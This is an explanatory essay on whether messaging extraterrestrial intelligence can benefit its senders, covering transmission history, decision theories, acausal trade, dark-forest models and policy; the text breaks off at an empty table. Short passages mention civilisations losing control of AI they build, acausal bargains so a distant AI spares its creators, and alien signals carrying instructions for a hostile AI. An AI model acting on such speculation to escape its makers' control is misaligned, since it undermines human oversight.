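# Can a message broadcast into space change outcomes for its sender? Causal and acausal cooperation between distant civilisations

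## What has been sent, and how a message could matter to its sender

Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, or METI, is the deliberate sending of signals into space to possible recipients the sender cannot identify. In SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, astronomers mostly listen. People have sent METI signals since the 1960s, nearly always by radio. Some wanted to test a radar, and others wanted to greet the inhabitants of other planets. More recently, some writers have proposed broadcasts meant to benefit the sender, such as by getting help from an older civilisation or better treatment from a powerful AI.

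A message sent from Earth in December 2026 to a star 50 light years away would arrive in December 2076. If somebody there heard it, understood it and answered at once, the answer would reach Earth in December 2126. As Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) note in *The Search for Technosignatures*, the wait for a reply from a target x light years away is at least 2x years. Material help would take longer. A ship that set out on receipt of the message and travelled at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 500 years, reaching Earth 550 years after the transmission. Hardly anyone alive at the time of sending could gain from a reply, although their descendants might.

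A reply of this kind is an example of causal influence, which travels from sender to recipient no faster than light. Some philosophers and AI researchers believe that our choices can also have acausal influence. If similar agents elsewhere tend to choose as we do, our choosing well may go together with their choosing well, even though no signal passes between us. If this disputed idea is right, the decision to send a message could matter more than the message, and we might not need to transmit anything.

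### Six decades of messages

The oldest signal on the usual lists was sent to Venus in November 1962. The staff of a planetary radar at Evpatoria, in Crimea, transmitted three words in Morse code: *Mir* (Russian for both "peace" and "world"), *Lenin* and *SSSR*. According to *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part II* (Williams, 2026), the main purpose was to test the radar, and the echo came back after about four and a half minutes. Many scientists then thought that Venus might be habitable. Vidal and colleagues count this as the first METI transmission. The Russian radio scientist Alexander Zaitsev, in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, starts his count in 1974, which seems the better choice if a message must have an intended reader.

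On 16 November 1974 the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico celebrated an upgrade of its 305-metre telescope by sending 1,679 bits towards M13, a cluster of several hundred thousand stars. The bits formed simple pictures of the telescope, the Solar System, DNA and a human figure. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2011) gives the rate as 10 bits a second, so the message took less than three minutes to send. *Colloquium* (2026), a review of radio astronomy at Arecibo, puts M13 about 22,000 light years away, so a reply would take at least 44,000 years to arrive. The review describes the transmission as more a demonstration than an attempt at communication.

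The people involved have said much the same. HISTORY.com's *The Arecibo Message, an attempt to communicate with extraterrestrials* quotes Donald Campbell, a Cornell University astronomer, who called it "strictly a symbolic event". Frank Drake, who was responsible for composing the message, told National Geographic that it would inform any recipient of our existence, but that "it was also a message to ourselves", because it showed what a civilisation can do to contact others. The message could provide this second benefit even if nobody lived in M13, but only if it was transmitted, because printing the same 1,679 bits in a journal would have shown nothing about what the telescope could do.

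The next large messages were sent from Evpatoria a quarter of a century later. According to *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (2019), Soviet and Russian researchers only searched for signals until the late 1990s, and Zaitsev led all the transmissions that followed. Cosmic Call 1 was a small encyclopaedia of 370,967 bits in an artificial language. The Teen Age Message combined a pure tone, music from a theremin (an electronic instrument whose sound is close to a single frequency) and a set of digital images. Cosmic Call 2 included fragments of all three earlier messages. The table gives Zaitsev's figures and arrival dates calculated from his distances.

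| Message | Sent | Target | Minutes on air | Energy (megajoules) | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arecibo | 1974 | Cluster M13 | 3 | 83 | after more than 20,000 years |
| Cosmic Call 1 | 1999 | 4 Sun-like stars | 960 | 8,640 | 2051–2069 |
| Teen Age Message | 2001 | 6 Sun-like stars | 366 | 2,200 | 2047–2070 |
| Cosmic Call 2 | 2003 | 5 Sun-like stars | 900 | 8,100 | 2036–2049 |

The earliest possible answer to any of these would therefore arrive around 2069. Cosmic Call 1 radiated roughly a hundred times as much energy as the Arecibo message, but spread it over 16 hours, and *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) judges it very unlikely that anyone could detect it even at nearby stars. In 1983, Japanese astronomers sent a smaller message to Altair, 16.7 light years away. A prompt reply could have arrived by 2017, but nobody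 has reported one.

Zaitsev's reasons for sending messages have little to do with the sender's interests. He distinguishes "active SETI", which means transmitting to attract attention so that a search may succeed, from METI proper, which is meant to benefit the recipients by telling them that they are not alone. He concedes that this altruistic case persuades only a few people, and adds that if every civilisation listens and none transmits, all searches are pointless. The sender could benefit only under this second argument, and only if other civilisations reason the same way.

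Since 2003 the senders have become more varied. A snack company transmitted an advertisement in 2008. In October 2017 METI International, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, and a group of artists sent a message to Luyten's star, 12.36 light years away. It was designed to provoke a response, which could arrive in 2042 at the earliest, but Scientific American reported that the organisation's president, Douglas Vakoch, said the main goal was to lay a foundation for later work. The organisation announced a second transmission for October 2022, from Goonhilly Earth Station in England, according to *New message to aliens will reflect on Earth in danger* (2022). In October 2023 the tourism bureau of Lexington, Kentucky, broadcast an invitation to visit the city to any residents of the TRAPPIST-1 system, according to Newser's *This City Wants Space Aliens to Come Visit* (2024). Arecibo can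 no longer send messages because its telescope collapsed in December 2020. *The Last Arecibo Message* (2024) presents the final message that the observatory developed.

Vidal and colleagues find that, as of 2026, transmissions remain few but continue, and no policy guides or limits them. The nearest thing to a rule is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), under which researchers who confirm a detection should not reply until international consultations, through the United Nations and other bodies, have considered a reply. A footnote excludes messages sent before any detection, so anyone with access to a suitable dish may still send them. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025) lists an earlier attempt to address sending messages, a draft declaration from 1995.

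### Choosing alike without contact

No known message has received an answer. Whether the decision to send one could matter anyway is partly a question in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cannot communicate each decide, once, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell of the table is player A's payoff, and the second is player B's.

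| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. A does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for B. Two players who reason this way end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

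Causal decision theory (CDT), the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, supports this reasoning. Let r be the probability that B cooperates. A can expect 3r from cooperating and 5r + (1 − r), or 1 + 4r, from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + r, which is always positive. The calculation uses the same r for both acts. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) explains that the standard analysis of such games holds the opponent's choice fixed while a player compares options.

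This assumption looks less natural if B is a near-copy of A, with the same memories and habits of thought, facing the same problem in another room. Although nothing passes between the rooms, if A decides to cooperate, A learns something about what B is likely to do. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, credit the writer Gary Drescher with developing this line of thought, in which an agent uses its own behaviour to predict the behaviour of similar agents.

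Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Suppose the two players make the same choice with probability p, whichever choice A makes. Cooperation then brings A an expected payoff of 3p, because A gets 3 if B matches and nothing otherwise. Defection brings 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p), or 5 − 4p. EDT recommends cooperation when

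3p > 5 − 4p, that is, when p > 5/7, or about 71%.

At p = 0.9, the expected payoff is 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. At p = 0.5, where A's choice gives no evidence about B's, it is 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. A follower of CDT defects at every value of p, because B's choice does not depend causally on hers and cooperating would only lower her own payoff. She can hold this view while accepting that B will probably match her choice, and even while predicting that both will finish with 1. A follower of EDT cooperates if players who cooperate in this situation tend to do better than players who defect.

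The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Fourny's version of the game, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and a lone defector gets 3, it rises to 3/4. More importantly, two players can often make the same choice without their choices being linked. Suppose B cooperates 95% of the time regardless of what A does. If A cooperates, the two will nearly always match. Yet A can expect 2.85 from cooperating and 4.8 from defecting, so EDT recommends defection. The correlation that matters is how much evidence one agent's choice gives about the other's.

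The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave another argument for cooperation, which he called superrationality. The game is symmetric, so if there is a rational choice, it must be the same for both players. Equally rational players should therefore expect to choose alike. That leaves only two possible outcomes, 3 each or 1 each, so both cooperate to get 3. The argument requires A and B to be equally rational and to know it, but they don't need to share memories or a history.

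Superrational players can follow the same policy and still act differently. In another of Hofstadter's examples, recounted on LessWrong, each of twenty players may ask for a billion dollars, but a player who asks gets the money only if nobody else does. If they all ask, or all hold back, nobody gets anything. Their best shared policy is for each to ask with a probability of one in twenty. The chance that exactly one asks is then about 38%, so the policy is worth about 19 million dollars to each player on average.

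Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that an agent should choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Against an exact copy, A in effect chooses for both players, so it cooperates. Against a near-copy, A's choice depends on the probability s that B runs the same procedure. If B cooperates half the time when running a different procedure, cooperation is worth 3s + 1.5(1 − s) and defection s + 3(1 − s), so A should cooperate when s is above 3/7. At s = 3/7 the players make the same choice with probability 5/7, which is EDT's threshold for cooperating, so FDT and EDT lead to the same choice in this example.

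EDT and FDT can disagree when the correlation comes from something other than a shared decision procedure. Suppose a drug in the water supply makes people more inclined to cooperate, and neither player knows whether they both drank it. On a simple reading of EDT, A's cooperation is evidence that B will cooperate, and this counts in favour of cooperating. FDT gives that evidence no weight, because the drug is not part of a procedure that the two players share. (Defenders of EDT can answer that A would notice the inclination first, after which the act adds little evidence about B.) The distinction matters for distant civilisations because they might resemble us in how they reason or only in the circumstances that shaped them.

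### Four routes from a message to a benefit

The most familiar route is for a recipient to detect the message, understand enough of it to respond, and act on it. Some people still hope for rescue from outside. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) presents contact with well-meaning civilisations as a way to reduce risks that humans create for themselves, although it proposes searching for them rather than broadcasting to them. A response would usually involve a long delay, but Vidal and colleagues describe an argument by Vakoch that a transmission might prompt observers already inside the Solar System to respond, which would take hours rather than decades. A recipient could also respond with hostility and leave the sender worse off.

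A second possibility is that the choice to send is linked to choices made elsewhere. If our decision to transmit is evidence that other civilisations transmit too, we may gain even if our signal reaches no one, provided one of theirs reaches us. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal to benefit the values of similar agents throughout a very large universe because doing so is evidence that they benefit ours. It needs no signal from anyone, and a civilisation could take part by changing how it behaves at home. A transmitter matters to ECL only if transmitting is itself the cooperative act.

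The message might instead change what an AI on Earth does. An AI built in the coming years could learn from ordinary records that someone had sent a message, and could act differently because of what it said or who might one day read it. The effect would be causal and could come within years, long before the signal reached its target. One reason to transmit the text rather than simply publish it is that nobody can recall a signal that has left, whereas people can delete a document. This matters only if the AI cares whether the signal is really on its way.

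Finally, civilisations that fare well might help those that fail, for example those that lose control of the AI they build. For an ordinary rescue, the rescuers would have to learn that the failing civilisation exists, from a broadcast or by some other means, and arrive in time. Help through acausal trade would need no signal. In such a trade, each side does what the other wants, without any contact, because it predicts that the other will do the same. A successful civilisation might, for instance, give a distant AI something it values because it predicts that this AI will spare the people who made it. Contributors to LessWrong set out demanding conditions for such trades. Each party must think it likely enough that the other exists, each must be able to predict the other well, and the weaker must have something worth offering to the stronger. A broadcast could help meet the first condition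 by showing that its senders exist, but only to those the signal has already reached.

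## If the message is received: hopes of help and fears of attack

A civilisation that hears a message from Earth might help us, attack us or do nothing. Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, writes the value of sending as

U = p × M − C,

where p is the probability that another civilisation detects the message, M is the expected value to humanity of its response, and C is the financial cost. Most of the disagreement is about whether M is positive or negative, but there is also a catch in p. If the other civilisation would have found Earth anyway, the message deserves credit or blame only for what it changes, such as an earlier discovery or a different response.

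### Reasons to expect a benefit

In *Rationale for METI*, Zaitsev (2011) adds to his altruistic case a benefit that needs no reply. He credits Sebastian von Hoerner with the idea that advanced civilisations may die out from apathy, and Nikolai Kardashev with the idea that they have a natural need to transmit. Zaitsev suggests that a society that forbids itself to send messages would become isolated and lose interest in its own future. His only support for this is his sense that such a life would be dull. Humans sent nothing to the stars for almost all of their history and did not die out from apathy. If the benefit is real, it comes from being free to transmit and does not depend on anyone listening.

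Douglas Vakoch's argument depends on someone receiving the message. As Haqq-Misra summarises it, any civilisation we contact will almost certainly be more advanced than ours, and may neither leak radio waves nor beam them at us. If it already knows about Earth, we may have to transmit first, as the younger civilisation. The same would apply to any observers already inside the Solar System.

A message could end the watchers' silence only if they know about us, are willing to talk, and are waiting to be addressed. They might treat a deliberate message as consent or as a sign of maturity, but we have no evidence that anyone follows such a rule. Watchers close enough to monitor Earth could also read an invitation in a newspaper, so a transmitter helps only if they insist on a dedicated signal. There is no known reply to any of the signals sent since 1962.

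In *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) call a radio request for help "a gesture of desperation" unless the helpers are already hiding in the Solar System, because a reply from another star would take decades and would probably come too late. The delay matters less for slow dangers, or if survivors could still use any advice in the reply.

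They also discuss the possibility that, after humanity is extinct, aliens might find our remains, or information about us, and bring us back to life. Radio signals carry some of this information, but Turchin and Denkenberger prefer a store in the cold craters at the Moon's poles, which they think would be fairly cheap. The store can last millions of years until a visitor comes, whereas a radio signal passes each star once and somebody has to be listening at the time. Radio is also slow. An uncompressed human genome takes up about 6 billion bits. At the 60 bits a second that Zaitsev estimated for the Evpatoria radar, with a very large receiver 70 light years away, sending one genome would take more than three years. A short broadcast could at most give the store's location.

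### Borisenko's benevolent neighbours

These hopes would be more realistic if helpers lived nearby. Aleksey Borisenko argues that they do in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, dated 30 November 2026. His argument has five steps:

1. A civilisation that settles other star systems soon loses control of its settlements, which could then destroy it. To survive, it must learn to cooperate with neighbours it does not rule.
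2. Cooperating neighbours can defend one another against an aggressor. Cooperative civilisations therefore outlast hostile ones, which remain rare.
3. Settlement continues for practical reasons. Stars drift apart, so a civilisation that wants cheap communication with its neighbours has to found a new settlement about every 100,000 years. Within a billion years, settlers occupy between 1% and 99% of the habitable planets in the Galaxy's disc.
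4. At least one such civilisation is therefore almost certain to live within 100 light years of Earth, and the nearest probably lives within about 30.
5. These civilisations want to reach young ones before they destroy themselves or turn hostile. They can do so almost for free, by using their communication lasers as beacons between ordinary transmissions.

Borisenko expects the beacon to be an infrared laser that shines for about a day, perhaps once a decade, which would explain why nobody has noticed it. A message with instructions for replying would follow. It might also include statistics on how young civilisations usually fail, which could help us survive our own technology.

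The claim that someone lives within 100 light years depends on the settlement step. The exact share of habitable planets settled, anywhere from 1% to 99%, matters little because typical distances grow only with the cube root of scarcity. If habitable planets lie about 10 light years apart, which is Borisenko's lower estimate, settling 1% of them would leave inhabited planets about 46 light years apart. The claim depends much more on whether settlement ever began. At least one civilisation in the Galaxy must have started spreading roughly a billion years ago, and its descendants must have kept going. Borisenko describes how settlement would proceed once under way, but gives no independent reason to think that it happened, and if intelligent life is too rare, his other premises don't apply to any actual civilisation.

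The claim that the neighbours would help us also depends on the steps about cooperation and beacons. Collective defence gives civilisations a reason to treat their allies well, but Earth is not an ally and has nothing to contribute to anyone's defence, so the motive for helping us has to come from the wish to rescue or study young civilisations. Borisenko is less confident here, and concedes that the motive for running beacons may be marginal and that a beacon might shine only once a century. He also accepts that a thousand years of searching without success would not fully refute his theory, which makes it hard to test.

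Even if Borisenko is right, his argument gives us more reason to listen than to transmit. A beacon's light may already be on its way, so we might not have to wait for a round trip. He estimates that a suitable search would cost less than one dollar per person per year. Broadcasting first would help only if these neighbours had overlooked us.

### The case for silence

The fear of being heard dates back to the first large message, the Arecibo transmission of 1974. Zaitsev recalls that the radio astronomer and Nobel laureate Martin Ryle afterwards publicly proposed a ban on further messages. The best-known version of the fear is now in Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), in which civilisations hide and destroy any others they find. Liu starts from two axioms: survival is a civilisation's first need, and civilisations keep growing while the matter in the universe stays constant.

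In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou (2026) models the idea as a game of incomplete information, in which no player knows whether another is hostile, and checks the proofs by computer. The two axioms are too weak on their own, because civilisations that could verify each other's intentions, enforce treaties or defend themselves easily might live in peace even if both held. Ou therefore adds five conditions: no higher authority exists, nobody can verify intentions, communication is slow, a weak civilisation may suddenly become strong, and striking first can be advantageous.

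The decision to hide comes before any contact. Let d be the amount by which broadcasting raises the chance of detection, and h the amount by which detection raises the chance of extinction. Let L be the loss from extinction, and G the benefits of contact that a hidden civilisation gives up plus the cost of hiding. Hiding is better when

d × h × L > G.

Suppose d and h are both one in a thousand. Broadcasting then adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, so a civilisation should hide if extinction is more than a million times as bad as the loss of G. If extinction outweighs every possible gain, a civilisation should hide however small d and h are, as long as both are above zero. Ou therefore regards the case for silence as the robust half of the dark forest argument.

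The weak point is h, because Ou assumes that detection makes extinction more likely and treats the benefits of contact, such as trade, as separate from survival. Borisenko, like anyone who sends a request for help, hopes that detection will make extinction less likely. Suppose a hidden civilisation has a 10% chance of destroying itself. If detection brought advice that cut this to 8%, along with a 1% risk of attack, its total risk would fall to about 9%. Then h would be negative, and a civilisation that cared only about survival should broadcast. So even a civilisation that puts survival first has to estimate how much help and how much harm to expect before it can decide. Timing still favours silence, at least for dangers expected this century, because advice from another star may arrive too late to prevent the disaster, while an attack does harm whenever it comes.

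Striking first is a separate decision, which arises once two civilisations have located each other. Let q be the probability that a strike destroys its target, and r the probability that the other side strikes. A civilisation that waits dies with probability r × q. In Ou's model, a civilisation that strikes is in danger only if its strike fails and the survivor hits back, so it dies with probability (1 − q) × q. Leaving aside the cost of the attack, striking is safer when

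r > 1 − q.

If strikes succeed 90% of the time, it is safer to strike once the other side is more than 10% likely to strike. If they succeed 30% of the time, the threshold is 70%.

The model can therefore have two equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Both sides strike if each expects the other to strike, and both wait and survive if each expects the other to wait. Liu's hunters are in the first equilibrium, but the axioms don't imply that they must be. Suppose that 10% of civilisations strike whatever happens, and that a peaceful civilisation thinks the others are equally likely to strike or to wait. Striking is then the safer choice only if strikes succeed more than 45% of the time.

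Ou also ran two simulations. In the first, a hundred civilisations passed on their habits to successors. Broadcasting fell from 70% of civilisations to 5% or less in every run, but striking first nearly disappeared too, because attackers mostly killed civilisations that had not noticed them and exposed themselves by doing so. In the second, civilisations grew and reasoned about what they saw, and the results were more worrying for a newcomer like Earth. Peaceful civilisations struck 68% of the civilisations they found that were at least five times smaller, but only 1% of their equals. They struck the smaller ones because those might grow and because attacking them took almost no resources. When Ou made strikes take a hundred times more resources, the share of all discoveries that ended in a first strike fell from 36% to 1%. Ou chose these settings for illustration, so we can't infer anything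 about real civilisations from the percentages, but the simulation does show that the conclusion depends heavily on the resources an attack takes.

### Would an attack be worth the risk?

The energy needed for an interstellar attack is unlikely to prevent one. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates that a one-tonne object moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries the energy of about 0.1 gigatons of TNT, roughly twice that of the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. At 99% of the speed of light it carries 131 gigatons, about twenty times the world's nuclear stockpile. Any civilisation that can send a fast probe to another star could therefore use it as a weapon. If a large probe approached at 12% of the speed of light, a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might give us 12 to 24 hours' warning.

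Killing everyone is harder. The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs released tens of thousands of gigatons by the usual estimates, and many species survived it. Turchin and Denkenberger think radioactive debris from an impact near the speed of light might kill the biosphere, but an attacker would want to be sure it would.

Korhonen's case against a first strike rests on this uncertainty. In the early Cold War, some American strategists wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it became too dangerous, and in 1954 a military study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war. The United States never attacked. One major reason was that no attack could reliably prevent retaliation, and losing even one city would have been a disaster. An interstellar attacker would know much less about its target. If a hostile civilisation 50 light years away launched a projectile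 at half the speed of light as soon as it received our message, the information used to choose its targets would be 150 years old when the projectile arrived.

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, quotes the equation Korhonen uses. To escape punishment, attackers must identify their targets, hit them, destroy them, and face no response from any other civilisation. If they are 95% sure of each, their chance of meeting all four conditions is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. That leaves about a 19% chance of punishment, which is a high risk for an unprovoked attack.

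This is less reassuring for us because Earth is an unusually easy target. We have no settlements in other star systems and no means of retaliating. If the attackers were certain of finding and destroying us, and 95% sure that nobody else would respond, their risk would fall to 5%. Korhonen replies that a civilisation with nothing to fear from us, now or later, has no reason to attack, so anyone who does attack must fear retaliation. But an older civilisation could fear what humans might become in a thousand years without fearing them now. According to the essay *Colder Wars*, mutual deterrence will fail in space and first strikes are close to guaranteed. This is plausible if a single strike can destroy every means of retaliation, as it perhaps could in our case.

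Earth's protection would then depend mainly on witnesses. Dam studies how far the possibility of unseen third parties undermines any decision based only on the two civilisations that have met. In one example, a civilisation faces a neighbour that is certain to keep attacking. If nobody else is involved, it can expect to survive for 2.63 turns out of three by striking and 1.91 by doing nothing, an advantage of 0.72 turns. Unseen parties might punish a strike, or help those who refrain, and could in the worst case put striking behind by almost 0.9 turns. Striking is therefore sure to remain the better bet only if the chance that a third party steps in is at most

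0.72 / (0.72 + 0.9), or about 45%.

This threshold falls to 40% over six further turns and to 4% over two hundred. Above the threshold, whether striking is the better choice depends on beliefs about the third parties.

Dam's result weakens the case for automatic attack, but it supports no other policy. An argument for restraint that considers only the two known parties is open to the same objection. Other writers have used unseen parties to defend restraint more directly. Dam quotes Chao Yu, who argued in 2015 that a civilisation should stay hidden and leave others alone, since an attack may attract a more dangerous civilisation. In 2024, Karim Jebari and Andrea Asker argued that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many more exist and that something has kept them from attacking us.

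The age of the Galaxy also narrows the range of possible attackers. Vidal and colleagues calculate that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the Galaxy 4,500 times since Earth formed. An ancient civilisation that wanted to prevent rivals has therefore had plenty of time to leave weapons here, and Korhonen points out that waiting for us to develop technology first would have been a poor strategy. This makes the most worrying attacker a civilisation at about our own stage, able to launch a probe but not to settle other systems. Turchin and Denkenberger consider it unlikely that one exists at the right distance and the right moment.

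They consider sending messages less dangerous than listening for them. They expect our signals to reach only stars within a few hundred light years before humans build a superintelligence that could defend the Solar System. A search can pick up signals from perhaps ten billion times as many stars, and one of those signals might contain instructions for building a hostile AI, with promises of advanced technology as bait. This is a problem for Borisenko's plan, in which humans would find a signal and follow its instructions, because we would need a way to tell a benevolent sender from one that was pretending.

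Korhonen thinks the recipients face a similar problem. A paranoid civilisation that hears a friendly greeting has to consider that it may be bait, sent by someone powerful to draw out aggressors and destroy them. He therefore thinks messages carry relatively little risk, and worries more about interstellar probes, which other civilisations could mistake for weapons.

### Is Earth already visible?

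If others can already find us, a message adds little danger. Oxygen in Earth's atmosphere has marked the planet as a likely home of life for hundreds of millions of years. Zaitsev adds that the radar signals astronomers use to study objects in the Solar System are about a million times more likely to be detected than messages addressed to aliens. Planetary radar also helps to track dangerous asteroids, so he thinks a ban on powerful transmissions would leave us more exposed to asteroids to avoid an alien attack he considers imaginary.

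Radio links with spacecraft also give away our presence. NASA's Deep Space Network sends commands to distant probes from large dishes, and each beam continues past its target. Derrick and Isaacson (2023), in *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life*, compared the paths of such beams with a catalogue of stars within about 330 light years to work out which stars the beams will reach and when.

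*Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network* (2025) analyses twenty years of transmission logs from the Deep Space Network. Most of the signals went out near the plane in which the planets orbit, so the best place to notice them is on a line through Earth and Mars. An observer there who watched when the two planets lined up would have had a 77% chance of looking during a transmission. That is about 400,000 times the chance for a random observer at a random time, which is roughly two in a million. The 77% figure covers only timing. The observer would also need a sensitive enough receiver, and most stars are never on the line.

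Critics of METI can answer that these signals reveal less than a deliberate message would. Oxygen suggests life but not technology, so the lack of attacks during Earth's long oxygen-rich history shows at most that life alone does not provoke one. Our technology has been visible for a much shorter time, as powerful radars have operated only since the 1960s. A projectile launched at half the speed of light as soon as the radar signals arrived could have reached us by now only from within about 20 light years. Our survival so far is therefore weak evidence that radio signals are safe.

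A message can also be easier to notice than a stray beam, because its senders can choose a promising star, transmit for hours, repeat the signal and give it a clearly artificial pattern. Zaitsev's comparison with radar is about the chance that somebody somewhere detects a signal. It doesn't cover how much a strong, repeated message would raise the chance of detection at the target star.

Finally, a message shows that its senders want to make contact. A friendly recipient might have been waiting for this, as Vakoch hopes. A fearful recipient would learn much less, because a hostile civilisation could send the same greeting. In Ou's terms, a signal proves goodwill only if a hostile civilisation would lose more by sending it than it would gain from being trusted, while a friendly one could still bear the loss. A few hours of radio transmission would not meet this test. Giving away one's position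 is riskier, but the most powerful civilisations have the least to fear from doing so.

If other civilisations already know about us, the case for sending a message is also weaker, because they can already decide to help. Advocates who say that messages are harmless because everyone can see Earth have to explain what benefit a message would still bring. The main possibility is that others may want to be invited before they help.

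### Who decides for Earth?

Haqq-Misra sets out three policies, each of which starts from a different assumption about M, the value of a response.

| Policy | Assumed value of M | Messages before any detection | Earth's future visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary malevolence | Negative | None | Lower |
| Assumed benevolence | Zero or positive | Yes, if the benefits justify the cost | Higher |
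| Preliminary neutrality | Zero | Yes, if somebody is willing to pay | About the same |

Some supporters of precaution would wait to reply until humans are more morally mature, even if a search succeeds. Haqq-Misra asks why they would search at all if they plan no reply for hundreds or thousands of years. Under neutrality, humans would keep searching and sending until one succeeded, then stop all transmissions for a worldwide discussion.

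Haqq-Misra argues that we have to choose by assumption because no research can settle whether M is positive or negative before we detect another civilisation. He offers a proof based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can answer it. But Haqq-Misra's proof is backwards. To prove a question undecidable this way, he would need to show that a method for answering it would also solve the halting problem. He shows instead that a solution to the halting problem would answer the question about METI, which is also true of many easy questions, such as whether a number is even.

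Even without the proof, Haqq-Misra is right that we can't be certain how another civilisation would respond until we know that it exists. But a decision under risk needs probabilities rather than certainty, and research can change those. For instance, evidence that many old planets have had undisturbed life for billions of years would make attacks on living worlds seem less likely. So a temporary halt to messages while astronomers look for such evidence could make sense, although Haqq-Misra rejects a moratorium on these grounds.

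A preliminary estimate that a message has zero expected value could mean that nothing would happen, or that a small chance of rescue balances a small chance of extinction. A government that put survival first should accept the former but might well refuse the latter.

Nobody has the authority to choose among these policies for the whole planet. The International Academy of Astronautics' revised declaration doesn't cover messages sent before a detection, so the result is close to preliminary neutrality, though no government or international body adopted it as a policy. Zaitsev thought these questions went beyond the expertise of people who search for signals, so he once proposed a METI institute and a permanent study group within the Academy, but neither would have had the power to stop a transmission.

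If any group can transmit without the others' agreement, the decision falls to whoever is most willing to send. Suppose that sending is a mistake, that ten groups have suitable transmitters, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should transmit. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one transmits is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A moratorium would have to bind all ten groups to rule out a transmission.

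## Transmitting so that others will transmit

If every civilisation in the Galaxy adopted the moratorium that critics of METI want for Earth, they would all listen without sending, and every search for a message would fail. Zaitsev named this problem in *The SETI Paradox* (2006).

Zaitsev also estimated how many civilisations transmit. The Drake equation multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation stays detectable. Zaitsev added an eighth, the fraction of civilisations with suitable technology that send messages on purpose. By 2006 humans had run about a hundred search programmes, lasting several years in total, and had transmitted for 37 hours. He reasoned that we are "hardly peculiar", so the fraction elsewhere is probably close to zero too.

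Zaitsev is using our behaviour as a sample of one. If humans began to transmit regularly, the same method would give a higher estimate, and we could be more hopeful that somebody is transmitting to us. Anyone who concludes from this that we should transmit is arguing from linked choices, as Hofstadter's superrational players do. Centauri Dreams (2006), a website about interstellar exploration, read Zaitsev as making this argument. On that reading, our choices are probably not very different from those of other beings, so if we decide against METI, we are unlikely to hear from anyone.

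A broadcast might also cause others to transmit. *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence* (de Vladar, 2012) suggests that humans could be the ones who trigger active communication among civilisations. For this to work, our signal has to arrive and persuade whoever hears it to transmit, and we have to wait for the round trip. The argument from linked choices has none of these requirements. A message that reaches us in 2027 from a star 500 light years away left in 1527, so nothing we do now can have caused it. A follower of CDT therefore has no reason to transmit in the hope of receiving such a message. A follower of EDT might have one, if our decision to transmit is evidence that similar beings decided to transmit 500 years ago.

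Zaitsev's case depends on a link between whether we transmit and whether others do. Because of the long delays, he expects communication to be mostly one-way, so that we send messages to some civilisations and receive them from others that happened to choose us. The civilisations we hear from are then usually not responding to us, and in those cases our signal can't have caused them to transmit. He also says that only those who break the silence deserve to hear from others, but this claim about fairness gives us no reason to expect a message.

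The argument does require us to transmit. If we decided to send a message but only published it, that would be evidence that others only publish theirs. Transmitting with little effort would likewise be evidence that others do the same. Wright (2021) points out in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that deliberate messages so far have been very brief, narrowly aimed, and not much more powerful than a typical planetary radar signal. Cosmic Call 1 gave each of its four target stars an average of four hours. If others transmit as we have, we would need to be listening to the right star during the few hours when its signal reached us.

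### How much a link could be worth

A simple game with invented numbers shows what linked choices could add. Two civilisations each decide whether to transmit. If at least one does, they make contact and each gains v = 10. Transmitting reduces each sender's payoff by c = 4.

| | B transmits | B only listens |
|---|---|---|
| **A transmits** | 6, 6 | 6, 10 |
| **A only listens** | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each civilisation would prefer the other to transmit, but would do it itself if it were sure the other would not. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. A familiar example is a power cut in which somebody has to phone the electricity company and everyone hopes a neighbour will. A volunteer's dilemma isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because neither choice is always better.

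Suppose first that the choices are not linked, and that B transmits with probability q. A gets v − c by transmitting and an average of q × v by listening. A will leave its choice to chance only if these are equal, which gives

q = 1 − c/v = 0.6.

The same reasoning applies to B. Both stay silent 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so the chance of contact is 0.84.

Now suppose both know that they will settle on the same probability p, although chance then decides separately for each whether it transmits. Each can expect v × [1 − (1 − p)²] − c × p, which is highest when

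p = 1 − c/(2v) = 0.8.

They transmit more often because raising p now makes both of them more likely to do so.

| | Chance that each transmits | Chance of contact | Expected payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
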